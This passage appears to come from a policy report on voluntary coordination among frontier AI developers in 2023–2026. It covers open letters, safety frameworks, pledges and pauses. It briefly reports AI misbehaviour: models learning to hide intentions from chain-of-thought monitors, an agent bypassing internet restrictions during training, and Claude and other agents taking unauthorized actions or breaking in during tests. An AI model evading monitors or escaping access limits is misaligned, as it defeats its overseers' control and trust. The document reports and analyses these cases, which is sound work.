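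Secrecy protects both the public and a developer's lead, so keeping a model closed is weak evidence that its developer would give up anything for safety. Secrecy may even intensify the race, because in Gan's model of competition, developers race largely because they can keep a lead private. Publication norms thus changed developers' conduct most where the change also served their commercial interests.

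### The letters of 2023 and 2024

The Future of Life Institute's open letter of March 2023 called on all AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. More than 30,000 people signed it, including Elon Musk. No leading developer announced a pause, and Musk launched xAI within months. In April, Sam Altman said that OpenAI was not training GPT-5 and would not for some time. This was close to what the signatories wanted, but there is no good reason to think the letter changed his plans, and he criticized it for lacking technical detail. Most of the signatories had no control over a frontier training run, so their support gave OpenAI and Google little reason to expect restraint from each other.

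Two months later Altman, Hassabis and Dario Amodei all signed a one-sentence statement from the Center for AI Safety, a non-profit in San Francisco. It ranked the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war as a global priority. The statement was much easier for company leaders to sign because it committed them to nothing, and the developers carried on as before. It probably made the subject more respectable in politics, and Ursula von der Leyen, the president of the European Commission, quoted it in her annual address that September.

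The "Right to Warn" letter of June 2024 had 13 signatories, 11 of them current or former OpenAI employees. Six signed anonymously. The signatories wanted companies to drop agreements that forbid criticism, and to let staff raise concerns about risk anonymously with the board, regulators and a suitable independent organisation. They also wanted protection for people who went public after other routes had failed.

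Policy changed both before and after this letter. In May 2024, before the letter appeared, the news site Vox reported that OpenAI asked departing employees to accept lifelong bans on criticizing the company or risk losing their shares. OpenAI then released former staff from those terms, and later that year it published its policy on raising concerns. In 2025 California gave whistleblowers at frontier developers legal protection. The letter was one of several pressures, along with journalism and the threat of legislation, and nobody can say how much each contributed.

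None of these letters answered the objection that China would not slow down. The International Dialogues on AI Safety, which began in October 2023, bring together senior Western and Chinese scientists, including Yoshua Bengio and Andrew Yao, both winners of the Turing Award, computing's highest prize. In Beijing in March 2024, the participants agreed on "red lines" that no AI system should cross, including copying or improving itself without explicit human approval, helping to build weapons of mass destruction, and deceiving its creators. The dialogues show that prominent scientists from China and the West can agree on what to avoid, but most participants are academics who cannot bind any developer. Their agreement is only indirect evidence of what Chinese companies or the Chinese government would do.

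### Keeping models' reasoning readable

The most technical of these norms concerns how developers train their models. Many recent models write out intermediate steps in ordinary language, called a chain of thought, before they answer. A person or a second program can read these steps for signs that the model intends to misbehave. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni and colleagues, 2025) called this a new and fragile opportunity. Its 41 authors included researchers at OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, the UK government's AI Security Institute and several independent research groups.

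The opportunity to monitor a model's written reasoning is fragile because training can destroy it. If a developer penalizes a model for writing down a bad intention, the model may learn to leave the intention out of its text and act on it anyway. A developer could also adopt a design in which the model reasons mostly in internal numbers that nobody can read. Korbak and colleagues acknowledged that monitoring already misses some misbehaviour. They recommended that frontier developers consider how their development decisions affect monitoring, but did not ask them to rule anything out.

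The developers took up the subject quickly. OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (2025) tested how well a monitor can detect misbehaviour from a model's reasoning. The Frontier Model Forum, the industry's joint body, explained the method in a brief, *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2026). In a talk, *Chain of Thought Monitorability for AI Safety*, the 2025 paper's lead author welcomed the discussion of the issue in recent system cards (the safety documents that accompany new models) from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind.

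Korbak, Carroll and Baker, writing for OpenAI, restated the company's "ongoing commitment" not to apply optimization pressure directly to the reasoning of its frontier models. Under this commitment, OpenAI does not reward or punish a model during training for what it writes in its chain of thought. The company also said that, from GPT-5.4 Thinking onward, it would report how well each model can control its written reasoning, since a model with good control could hide things from a monitor. This reporting is new, but the training commitment was already in place, and outsiders mostly have to take OpenAI's word that it keeps it.

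Keeping a promise may not be enough to keep a model's reasoning easy to monitor. OpenAI acknowledges that the reasoning of its GPT-6 Astra models is harder to monitor than that of the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol, according to Webtekno's *İşten Çıkarılan 3 OpenAI Araştırmacısından Kritik Çağrı*. The main reason is that Astra writes less reasoning on some tasks, though Webtekno notes that this does not mean Astra easily fools monitors. Inc. Russia reported that an OpenAI study of its models from GPT-5 to Astra linked the loss of transparency to greater capability, design choices, training methods and efforts to save computing power.

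The last of these causes connects the norm to competition between developers. Earlier OpenAI research, also described by Inc. Russia, found that a smaller model with a long chain of thought can sometimes match a stronger model with a short one. The smaller model is easier to monitor but uses more computing power, so a developer that chooses it pays more for every query. A rival can choose the cheaper option without breaking any promise about optimization pressure. A norm that covered the result, such as a minimum score on an agreed monitoring test, would be harder to satisfy with a model that is difficult to monitor, but complying with it would also cost more.

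OpenAI has since dismissed three of the 2025 paper's authors, Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang. According to Webtekno, OpenAI accused them of breaking its policies by sharing sensitive information with an outside AI safety organisation, and denied that the dismissals were related to their raising safety concerns. The three have called for developers to keep working on ways to monitor reasoning, and OpenAI says it agrees. Even if the dismissals were justified, other employees may now hesitate to take a concern outside the company, which the Right to Warn signatories wanted them to be able to do.

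### *Pacing the Frontier*

A week after OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face breach on 21 July 2026, employees of rival developers published a joint statement, *Pacing the Frontier*. It says the leading companies believe they could be close to automating AI research, which might speed up progress "beyond our ability to understand or control the resulting systems". It argues that society may therefore need a way to gain time, but that each company and country is under pressure not to slow down alone, and the tools for slowing the whole frontier do not yet exist. The signatories ask only that the US government support an international effort to develop those tools. They do not call for an immediate slowdown or commit to any action themselves.

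Two non-profits, Guidelight AI Standards and Encode AI, helped organise the statement, according to The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research*. Axios reported that Altman said OpenAI had helped shape its language. He did not sign it, but many of the people just below him did, including chief scientist Jakub Pachocki and chief research officer Mark Chen. Amodei and several other Anthropic co-founders signed, as did Meta AI's chief scientist, Shengjia Zhao, and Google DeepMind's chief strategy officer, Jasjeet Sekhon. Sutskever, now at Safe Superintelligence, also signed, according to Willison. Musk's company was the only conspicuous absence, according to thezvi's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*.

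An unofficial copy of the *Pacing the Frontier* list from the day of publication contains 1,134 signatures, of which 267, or nearly a quarter, are anonymous. The list includes 533 signatures from Anthropic employees, 330 from OpenAI, 191 from Google and 62 from Meta. Andrew Trask used staff numbers from LinkedIn to estimate what share of each workforce had signed by that evening, and thezvi reproduces his estimate.

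| Company | Signatures | Staff on LinkedIn | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 546 | 5,567 | 9.8 percent |
| OpenAI | 350 | 10,473 | 3.3 percent |
| Google and Google DeepMind | 199 | 10,219 | 1.9 percent |

These shares are rough, and as thezvi notes, the organisers seem to have concentrated on senior people. The list's growth also soon slowed. It had more than 1,300 names by 4 August, when the US congressman Gottheimer backed it in *Gottheimer Supports "Pacing the Frontier" Petition, Future of Responsible AI Innovation* (2026), and 1,386 on 6 October, according to Diario TI's *Team Human reúne a creadores de YouTube para pedir límites* (2026). More than four fifths of the October total were listed on the first day, so the organisers had presumably gathered many names privately beforehand. This would have helped with the threshold problem, because nobody had to be the second person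 on a public list. The slow growth afterwards suggests that the early names did not set off a large cascade among the remaining staff, though many may never have seen the statement.

#### One text, many opinions

The wording made this breadth possible, because people could sign without agreeing on how bad the risks are or whether it is time to act. thezvi credits the organisers with distinguishing preparing for a slowdown from slowing down, choosing "pace" over "pause" or "shutdown", and not naming the worst dangers.

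Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which has long warned that advanced AI could kill everyone, thought this went too far. In a clause-by-clause critique that thezvi reprints, he called the statement progress but "a far cry from real candor". He objected that "emerging risks" could mean either today's security failures or the replacement of humanity. He would have written that society may need the option to stop before automated AI research accelerates out of control. thezvi also preferred that sentence but thought the word "stop" would have lost many signatories, and thezvi is probably right. In general, the more people must agree on a joint statement, the less readers can infer from it about what each signatory would support in practice.

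The signatories' published comments show that they disagreed about slowing AI development. Micah Carroll of OpenAI wrote that an internationally coordinated slowdown or even an indefinite ban on AI development might soon be urgent. Jeremy Hadfield of Anthropic did not think the pace was dangerous yet. Danny Sawyer of Google feared that an attempt at pacing could do more harm than good, but signed because a planned attempt would be better than a panicked one. Dylan Moore of OpenAI wanted the US to keep its lead and not slow down while competitors advanced.

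They also disagreed about who should be in charge. Francesca Surraco of Anthropic wanted binding regulation at once because the risks were too serious to leave to voluntary commitments. Joshua Achiam of OpenAI hoped that any new government tools would not be "expansive or excessive". Luke Drago of Thinking Machines, an AI start-up, warned that many plans for a slowdown would concentrate control of AI in a few hands. These people could all support research into tools for pacing, but they might well disagree about whether to use the tools once they existed.

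#### What the statement made common knowledge

John Schulman, the chief scientist of Thinking Machines and a co-founder of OpenAI, signed because the statement "helps establish common knowledge about the possible need for coordination mechanisms". Something is common knowledge when everyone knows it, knows that the others know it, and so on. If every developer privately surveyed its own researchers and found them worried, each might still race because it would not know that its rivals' researchers felt the same. A public list with names from every developer removes that uncertainty. Jeff Klingner of Google similarly commented that coordination becomes possible once people at every company, and in both China and the US, see that the others also want to slow down.

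The statement established less than Klingner hoped for. It showed that more than a thousand employees want the option of pacing, but the assurance game depends on whether a rival would actually be careful. Signatures from senior people such as Pachocki and Amodei are better evidence of this, because they have a say in what their companies train. But a chief scientist who wants the tools to exist may still vote to race until they do. Schulman wrote that he would also like developers to start designing such mechanisms voluntarily, before the government gets involved, which the joint text does not mention.

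#### Endorsements from the companies

Anthropic and OpenAI both endorsed the statement. Anthropic said its own research pointed to the need for such tools. OpenAI said AI progress might at some point become so fast that "the world will need to pace the rate of AI advancement", according to The Business Times' *Tech employees call for US-backed global effort to manage risks*. Neither endorsement included a commitment about the company's own training or releases.

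Both companies had already called for the ability to slow AI development in June, according to Gizmodo's *OpenAI Joins Anthropic in Call for International AI Watchdog*, so their employees had not pushed them into this position. OpenAI did pause testing after the Hugging Face breach while it improved its containment, but Altman was already describing that pause in an interview published the same day as the statement. He also said that any industry slowdown must not feel like "collusion among the frontier labs", according to The Straits Times' *AI industry slowdown may be needed after security scare, leaders warn*. The statement led to no clear action in July, but it may have made it easier for Amodei to publish a plan for pacing in September by showing that many of his rivals' senior researchers accepted the idea.

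### Protests, resignations and public campaigns

Employees can put more direct pressure on their companies. Earlier in 2026 the Pentagon designated Anthropic a supply chain risk because the company would not let the military use its models for domestic mass surveillance or fully autonomous weapons. Nearly 1,000 employees of Google and OpenAI then signed a letter, "We Will Not Be Divided", urging their companies to resist pressure for looser limits. Both companies were negotiating to accept the arrangement Anthropic had rejected, according to TechRadar's *Hundreds of Google and OpenAI employees sign open letter urging limits*. Restraint is costly in a race because competitors can profit from it, and these employees were trying to stop their own employers from doing so.

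Bansal (2026) reported in *Tech Workers Are Fighting Against Silicon Valley's AI Push* that Google DeepMind staff in the UK voted in May to unionize, partly to oppose military use of the company's AI. Over 1,600 Meta workers signed a petition against the collection of data from their computers to train AI, about 26 times the number of Meta employees who had signed *Pacing the Frontier* on its first day. The two efforts reached different groups of staff, but people may well organize more readily against something their employer is doing to them than for an international effort that might slow AI later.

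Resigning is a stronger step. Jan Leike, who led OpenAI's work on controlling future AI systems, left in May 2024 and wrote that safety had taken a back seat to products. OpenAI lost some of its reputation and a skilled researcher, who moved to its rival Anthropic. The risk of such losses is supposed to drive a race to the top, in which companies compete to be safer. But a resignation removes a critic from the meetings where the company decides what to train, and the people who remain may care less about safety.

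Campaigners outside the companies have less information and less leverage over individual decisions, but they can reach far more people. In July hundreds of protesters marched to the offices of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, according to the Los Angeles Times' *They built AI. Now Silicon Valley workers protest its threat to jobs* (2026). Stop the AI Race, one of the groups behind the protests, wanted companies to pause training new models. The opposition has become broad, and *The Pro-Human AI Declaration* (March 2026) lists backers including the actors' union SAG-AFTRA, the Congress of Christian Leaders, the American Federation of Teachers and the campaign group Pause AI.

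Team Human, a campaign by YouTube creators, began on 3 October with support from the Center for AI Safety. Its participants ask followers to sign a call for "a global slowdown through international agreements". Team Human's *Keep Humans in Control of AI* proposes tracking the specialized chips used to train AI and creating an international watchdog modelled on the one for nuclear energy. The Center for AI Safety promised to deliver the signatures to lawmakers in Washington and Brussels that autumn. The creators have more than 300 million subscriptions between them, but Diario TI points out that this is not a count of unique people or signatures.

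Most of these campaigns target governments, but they are still relevant to voluntary coordination because a developer that expects public anger or strict regulation after a disaster has more to lose from a race. Some campaigners reject the voluntary approach altogether. After several company leaders called for a slower pace in September, the digital rights group Fight for the Future replied in *don't trust the AI bros. But take the danger of AI seriously* (2026) that the industry could not regulate itself, and that people should believe its warnings of danger but demand strict regulation.

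### What a signature costs

Critics often object that people risk little by signing an open letter, so their signatures are weak evidence of what they will do. A signature is informative only to the extent that people who mean it are more likely to sign than people who don't. Suppose that 30 percent of employees who would accept a real slowdown sign a letter, and 10 percent of those who would not. Learning that an employee signed then triples the odds that they would accept a slowdown. If the employer endorses the letter and the second group becomes just as likely to sign, a signature is no longer evidence of willingness to slow down. This problem applies to *Pacing the Frontier*, because an Anthropic employee who signed it was publicly agreeing with the chief executive. A signature from a Meta employee may be better evidence of conviction, as may one that an employee gave under their own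 name before knowing how their employer would react.

Daniel Kokotajlo's departure from OpenAI in 2024 was much more informative. He refused to sign the company's non-disparagement agreement although he expected to lose shares that made up most of his family's wealth. OpenAI later let him keep them. He then helped to organise the Right to Warn letter. Few people will take such a risk, however, so a norm that depended on it would have few supporters.

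The best reply to the objection is that a signature can still be useful to others even if it demands little of the signer. A reader of thezvi's article who sometimes talks to policymakers commented that policymakers know they can't judge which AI issues matter, so credible public statements "give them cover" to act. Gottheimer's support is a small example. He cited the letter while calling for "clear, mandatory rules of the road", which is more than its signatories had jointly requested. Colleagues and journalists can also quote the letter if a chief scientist who signed it later opposes the tools it calls for.

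Another reader of thezvi doubted that employees could change US policy this way, and argued that their letters work when they put pressure on management. The reader cited the letter OpenAI employees wrote in November 2023, after the board dismissed Altman. More than 700 of about 770 employees threatened to leave for Microsoft, which was ready to hire them, unless the board resigned and reinstated him. He returned within days. Some of the same people signed *Pacing the Frontier*, which contains no threat to leave.

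## Safety policies that one company adopts and rivals copy

Job candidates can put pressure on an AI developer by working elsewhere and telling it why, and Dario Amodei bases much of his case for a race to the top on this. The second part of *We Must Pace the Frontier* describes how a safety practice, X, spreads from one company to others. Anthropic adopts X and becomes known for it, and some candidates choose Anthropic over other employers for that reason. Amodei asks them to tell the companies they turned down. Once a few candidates have done so, he writes, those companies "almost without fail" become much more interested in X. Customers and journalists sometimes have a similar effect. Rivals can also pick up technical methods directly once Anthropic has published them.

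Amodei is well placed to see this happen, but in that passage he doesn't give an example of X or say how many companies adopted it. A company can also become interested in a practice without adopting it. thezvi adds that candidates who want to fit in at Anthropic have a reason to praise X whatever they think of it, so rivals may overestimate how much recruits care about it.

Suppose a rival loses v in recruits, customers and goodwill if it lacks safety practice X, and loses c if it adopts X. The rival adopts X if v is greater than c, so practices with a small c should spread widely and those with a large c hardly at all, which outsiders can check. If recruits can't tell whether a company follows a practice or has only announced it, the rival can recover v by announcing X without adopting it.

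### The spread of safety frameworks

Anthropic published its Responsible Scaling Policy, the first safety framework, in September 2023. The company borrowed the idea of safety levels from biology laboratories. According to Infobae's *El dilema de Anthropic* (2025), a model at level 2 might give instructions for a biological weapon, but not reliably, and not in more detail than a web search would. A model at level 3 could significantly help someone with basic technical knowledge build one. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* recounts that Anthropic promised to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next level.

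OpenAI followed with its Preparedness Framework, Google DeepMind with its Frontier Safety Framework, and Meta and xAI with frameworks of their own. All of them tie safeguards to dangerous capabilities, but they differ in what they measure and how strict they are.

| Developer | First version | How it judged danger | What set it apart |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | September 2023 | One safety level for the whole model | A promise to pause training as well as release |
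| OpenAI | December 2023 | Low, medium, high or critical risk in each of four areas | No release above medium risk and no further development above high, after safeguards |
| Google DeepMind | May 2024 | Critical capability levels in each area | Separate measures against theft and against misuse |
| Meta | February 2025 | Whether the model would uniquely enable a catastrophic attack | Only cyber, chemical and biological threats |
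| xAI | February 2025 (draft) | Mainly scores on published tests | In the final version, a limit of 50 percent on lying in an honesty test |

The sequence suggests that rivals copied the policy, as Amodei intended. TIME's *Inside Anthropic* reported in 2024 that he hoped the policy would press competitors to make similar commitments and eventually inspire binding rules. In its own review of the policy, Anthropic credits it with getting OpenAI and Google DeepMind to write frameworks, according to thezvi's *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*.

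Developers also had reasons besides Anthropic's example to adopt safety policies. The research group now called METR was promoting such policies to developers in 2023, and the British government asked the leading companies to publish theirs before its AI summit that November. OpenAI announced in October 2023 that it was working on a policy. Meta and xAI published theirs around a deadline that they and 14 other companies had accepted at a summit in Seoul. Since January 2026, California's law SB 53 has required large frontier developers to publish a framework, so a new one is no longer evidence of a race to the top. Anthropic's example probably influenced OpenAI's framework the most and those published in 2025 the least.

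Its influence on legislation may have been greater. GovAI notes that the frameworks served as a foundation for SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and the European Union's rules. Lawmakers could require what several companies had already shown to be possible.

A framework can also change the behavior of the company that wrote it. In February 2025, Anthropic's safety staff warned Amodei that Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which was about to launch, might help people make biological weapons. He delayed the launch, even though he was closing a funding round that valued the company at more than $61 billion and rivals were preparing their own releases. After almost a week of tests, the team concluded that the model was less capable than it had feared, Infobae reports. The policy delayed the release only briefly, and because of the test result, Anthropic did not have to decide whether to hold the model back for longer.

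### Promises that depend on the least careful rival

Developers also wrote exceptions into their frameworks. Anthropic's first version allowed it to loosen its restrictions in an extreme emergency, such as a rogue state scaling up AI recklessly. In October 2024 it widened the exception, saying it might lower its safeguards if another developer passed a dangerous threshold without equivalent ones. It would then acknowledge the overall risk and press the US government to act. Google DeepMind wrote in February 2025 that its adoption of the protocols in its framework might depend on whether other developers adopted similar ones.

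Looser terms can spread between companies much as stricter ones do. OpenAI added a similar clause that April, allowing it to relax its requirements if a rival releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. It must first confirm that the risk has changed, publicly announce the adjustment, and judge that relaxing the requirements would not meaningfully increase the overall danger. It also promised to stay more protective than the rival.

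The usual argument for such clauses is that an unprotected model adds little risk if another is already available. This is reasonable for some kinds of misuse, since a criminal who can use the first model gains little from a second. The argument is much weaker for loss of control, because every poorly contained model is a separate chance of an accident. If four developers each run an independent 5 percent risk, the chance of at least one accident is 18.5 percent, even though each developer after the first adds less than 5 percentage points.

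### Anthropic drops its pledge to pause

Anthropic had already weakened one of its promises before 2026. In 2023 it promised to define safety level 4 by the time it reached level 3. In May 2025 it released Claude Opus 4 with level 3 protections without having fully defined level 4, according to Obsolete's *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments*. Anthropic replied that its policy contained capability thresholds for level 4, and that it had restructured the levels in 2024. The thresholds were less specific than what it had originally promised, which included tests for warning signs.

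On 24 February 2026, version 3.0 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy dropped the general pledge to pause. Anthropic now publishes a roadmap of safety goals and a report on its models' risks every three to six months. The chief executive, the chief science officer, the board and the trust that helps choose the board can each object to major advances in capability, as the second part of thezvi's *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* explains. The policy also separates what Anthropic will do alone from what it thinks the whole industry should do.

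An appendix to Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), headed "Commitments Related to Competitors", contains a narrower promise to delay. According to a reader's comment that quotes the appendix, posted on the fictional scenario *Anthropic's pause is the most expensive alarm in corporate*, Anthropic must "delay AI development and deployment as needed" if it is ahead, until it has a strong argument that it has contained the catastrophic risk or has used up its lead. Such a promise can bind only a company that is ahead, so if two companies each think they are level, neither has to wait. Amodei says that US developers are rarely more than a few months apart, so the delay could rarely last longer than that.

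Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, told TIME that unilateral commitments no longer made sense "if competitors are blazing ahead", according to Tech Trenches' *Anthropic Kept Every Promise It Could Afford*. He thought that one company pausing while the others continue doesn't make the world safer. Holden Karnofsky, who advocated the change, points out in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that Anthropic could always revise its scaling policy, and that it had warned in earlier versions that it might withdraw key commitments if rivals made no similar ones. He concedes that readers could easily have thought the policy was binding.

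thezvi thinks Anthropic broke promises on which people had relied, and so made it harder for developers and governments to trust each other in future, although he thanks the company for announcing the change in advance. Tech Trenches, a software engineer's blog, notes that Anthropic made the pledge when investors valued it at about $4 billion and dropped it at $380 billion, but does not claim that one caused the other. Max Tegmark of the Future of Life Institute blames the companies for the race they now cite as a reason. If they had pushed to turn their voluntary commitments into law, he argues in Atlas Daily's *Anthropic Rewrites Safety Pledge, Says It Will Race Rivals*, it might not have escalated.

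Kaplan's reasoning is plausible for a long pause by one company, though in Gan's model such a pause would still achieve something. thezvi's criticism holds even if Kaplan is right. A promise helps coordination only if rivals expect the company that made it to keep it when doing so puts it at a disadvantage. The rewrite gave them a reason to doubt that any developer would keep to its framework in that situation. Anthropic has also revised the policy more often since then. The changelog of the July 2026 version lists four versions in the first 29 months and five in the four and a half months from 24 February.

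### What companies held back in 2026

Individual companies have voluntarily restrained themselves since before the first safety framework. In the summer of 2022, Anthropic finished training the first Claude and decided not to release it. About three months later, OpenAI launched ChatGPT, and the race that Anthropic's CEO, Dario Amodei, had wanted to avoid began anyway. TIME reported that the decision not to release Claude probably cost Anthropic billions of dollars. Amodei told the magazine that the decision was probably right but "not totally clear-cut".

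The first large case of 2026 involved Claude Mythos, a model unusually good at finding and exploiting software flaws. Anthropic had models of this class in February but kept them from the general public until June. Big Technology's *Anthropic’s Mythos is Here. Is OpenAI’s Spud Next?* reported that about 50 partners, including Apple, Microsoft and JPMorgan Chase, got access in April to strengthen their defences. According to *I take responsibility* (Constantin, 2026), Amodei estimates that Anthropic "likely sacrificed a significant chunk of a several-month model lead". By October, Anthropic was warning that a Chinese model, GLM-5.3, nearly matched Mythos at this kind of hacking.

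Big Technology questioned whether the warnings of danger were marketing or a way to hide a shortage of computing power. The partners could confirm that the model was powerful, but they could not know whether Anthropic had enough computing power to offer it to everyone. According to Tech Trenches, the restriction also failed to keep out an unauthorized group, which gained access to the model on the day of the announcement.

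#### Pauses after the summer's incidents

OpenAI stopped one type of training for two weeks after the Hugging Face breach and kept its largest planned run on hold until 28 August, according to its *Path to Astra* (2026). On 20 September, an agent in a training run got around restrictions on its internet access. OpenAI then paused "all other training, evaluation, and inference with tool-use" for its most capable models, the Press Trust of India reported in *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026). By 28 September, OpenAI had also halted the planned release of GPT-6.1 Astra because its researchers had concerns, according to KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model*.

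Shelving a finished model is particularly expensive because the company has already spent the money to train it, whereas delaying training also delays some of the spending. Developers recover much of a model's training cost in the few months before competitors catch up, according to the policy analyst Dean Ball (quoted in Willison, 2026). OpenAI still had something new to offer, however. It unveiled GPT-6 Sol on 22 September, minutes after Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5, according to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026).

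Anthropic disclosed at the end of August that it had paused some training of unreleased models for several weeks. It had moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy, and each reassigned team had to meet set security criteria before returning to its old work, according to Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026). These criteria give a pause a definite condition for ending. Anthropic's own staff decided whether the teams had met them.

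Anthropic was the second leading developer to disclose a pause in some of its AI training. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks*, traces the pause to two of Anthropic's own incidents, reported in late July. KTVU lists similar break-ins by Meta's and Google's models during security tests. Companies that discover the same fault in their systems within weeks of each other may all slow down independently. A company that held back after a rival did, with no incident or legal duty of its own, would be better evidence of copying.

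#### Anthropic's delay in the autumn

Amodei says that no incident prompted the six-week postponement of pretraining, from November to January, and that Anthropic will extend it if the safety work falls short. Reuters' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put 'speed limit' on AI improving* reported that the company used the time partly to find and fix more than 18,000 security issues in its internal systems. Anthropic also postponed the full internal deployment of one frontier model. Business Today's *Anthropic delays next AI model training by six weeks* reported that the company has put off the general release of some others until it can better detect and prevent misuse.

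Amodei calls six weeks substantial because US developers are rarely more than a few months apart, and rarely more than six to twelve months ahead of Chinese ones. Six weeks is nearly half of a three-month lead. It seems less substantial given how fast Anthropic is moving. In November, METR estimated that the company was improving its models about twice as fast as a year earlier. To return to its old average pace, Anthropic would have to stop completely for six weeks in every twelve, whereas in this case it continued smaller-scale research.

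Anthropic's shares rose 15.9 percent on the day Amodei announced the delay, according to WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*, so investors did not visibly treat the delay as a loss. Tech Trenches cautions that index funds had to buy the stock that same day, which makes the rise weak evidence of how investors reacted.

Rivals kept releasing models, and so did Anthropic. Freedom Bunker, which is hostile to Amodei's proposals, counts four Gemini 4 models from Google between mid-October and 18 November, and notes that the Chinese company Moonshot AI published Kimi K3.1 Pro on 4 November. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 on 9 November, although only vetted organisations could use Mythos 5.2. Anthropic's head of product management for research told CNBC, "We called for pacing, not pausing." A customer comparing the companies that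 autumn would have found little sign that Anthropic was slowing down. Any commercial cost of the delay will probably appear only in 2027, when Anthropic's next model arrives later than it otherwise would have.

### Fourteen days or ninety

Anthropic's other new measure addresses recursive self-improvement. For 14 days after the company finishes training a model that advances the frontier, it will not use that model for research meant to make later models more capable. Staff can use the model for security and safety research during the wait once Anthropic has cleared it for internal use, according to Mynavi News. Amodei describes the rule as a trial. He wants Congress to require a wait of 60 to 90 days, which an agency could extend.

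The wait delays research by much less than its full length, because researchers can continue with the previous model. Suppose a new model makes research 20 percent faster than the old one did. In a 14-day wait, the researchers do work that would have taken 11.7 days with the new model, so they lose 2.3 days. In a 90-day wait, they would lose 15 days. The rule is also meant to give people time to study the new model before researchers use it to help build another, and a longer wait gives them more time.

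The effect of a given wait also depends on how often new models appear. Anthropic's September and November releases were 48 days apart. If Anthropic trained frontier models at that rate, a 14-day wait would take up less than a third of the interval. A 60-day wait would be longer than the interval, so each model would be obsolete before it could help with capability research.

Reuters attributed the gap between 14 days and 60 to 90 days to competitive pressure. Gan's model predicts such a gap, because a developer acting alone will accept much less delay than it would under a common rule. Asking for a stricter law than one follows is therefore not necessarily hypocritical. But the 14-day rule fails a demanding test that Peter Wildeford, quoted by thezvi, proposed when Anthropic rewrote its policy. He would take it as a sign that voluntary self-governance has largely failed if Anthropic does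 not match the rules it wants for everyone, at least while it is in the lead.

### Can anyone outside confirm a delay?

Tech Trenches objects that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original November date, and nobody outside will see when training starts. A sceptic can always suppose that the company was simply late and took credit for the delay. Anthropic had already told investors of a delay in its prospectus, where a false statement carries legal risk, so outright invention is somewhat less likely. Tech Trenches accepts that Anthropic probably did move something.

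The 14-day rule is harder to check than a postponed training run. Someone would have to know when training ended, which jobs then used the new model, and whether each was safety work or capability work. The same experiment can often serve both purposes. According to The New Indian Express' *Who gets to set AI's speed?*, a data centre training an AI model's successor looks the same from outside as one answering users' everyday questions.

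Outsiders can notice a hold on releases more easily than the other two measures because a product is missing, but they still can't tell whether the product was ready. Employees could contradict a company's false account of any of these measures, at some risk to themselves.

In 2025, Amodei answered the broader charge of safety theatre by telling CBS News (*Anthropic CEO warns that without guardrails, AI could be on dangerous path*) that people could verify some of what Anthropic does now, while the rest would depend on the future. He now responds by letting in embedded evaluators and asking for legislation, since "no one should trust self-regulation by large tech companies as a complete solution". Evaluators could in principle check both the delay and the 14 days, but Tech Trenches found no statement in his essay that anyone does.

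### Racing in order to lead by example

Amodei concedes that a leading company can do more to raise its rivals' standards, but that being ahead also speeds up the whole field. thezvi replies that Anthropic is then racing to superintelligence in order to race to the top, and drawing others into both races. He thinks this isn't worth it, because he considers even Anthropic's best practice badly inadequate.

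Nathan Calvin of Encode AI made a related criticism in October. His complaints included Anthropic's deals for $500 billion of computing power, its heavy spending on automating AI research, the policy rewrite, and the company's remark that "you can't do safety from second place". *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (thezvi) reproduces Amodei's reply in full. In it, he describes the computing deals and research spending as ordinary business and the rewrite as necessary flexibility. He admits Anthropic could have handled some of the other matters better. He then lists nine decisions that helped safety at a commercial cost, among them the Mythos delay, strict filters on biology questions, support for SB 53, and a refusal to sell to companies under Chinese control.

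The list is good evidence that Anthropic gives things up for safety, but much weaker evidence that its rivals follow. Amodei says that competitors advertise their looser biology filters to win customers from Anthropic. He believes Anthropic is still the only frontier developer to refuse Chinese-controlled companies, including those that operate through third countries. When Anthropic refused the Pentagon's terms for military use, its app rose to the top of Apple's download chart, according to Atlas Daily, yet OpenAI and Google were negotiating to accept those terms. In each case, rivals valued good publicity or principle less than what they would have had to give up.

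Rivals have been quicker to follow when they had less to give up. Soon after Mythos appeared, OpenAI was planning to offer a cybersecurity product only to a small group of partners, though it may have decided this independently in response to the same danger. The clearest case of copying is the promise to admit embedded evaluators. Das (2026) reported in *Experts doubtful if AI race can be slowed down* that, within a day of Amodei's September essay, Sam Altman called it a great idea and said "we will do the same".

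Amodei notes that a race to the top still works to some extent when the company starting it trails its rivals, and the history of safety frameworks suggests that such a company can have considerable influence. When Anthropic published the first framework in September 2023, OpenAI's GPT-4 was the stronger model, and TIME described Anthropic as the smallest and least well-financed of the frontier developers. OpenAI published its own framework three months later. Anthropic did not have a model that outperformed GPT-4 until March 2024.

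## Joint pledges and codes of conduct

A company can change its own safety policy alone, as Anthropic did in February 2026. A joint pledge should be harder to abandon because several developers promise the same thing at the same time, usually in front of a government. Each knows that its rivals have promised too, and critics can hold them all to the same text. Such a pledge may be enough for developers that only need assurance that their rivals will keep it, but not for those that would gain by breaking it even then.

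### The parts of a pledge

How much a pledge reassures a developer depends on which competitors have signed it. A developer that worries mainly about Chinese competitors gains little from a pledge that only American companies have signed. Before the AI summit in Seoul in May 2024, the organisers of its safety commitments approached Chinese companies, but only one, Zhipu, signed (Singer, 2025, *DeepSeek and Other Chinese Firms Converge with Western Companies on AI Promises*).

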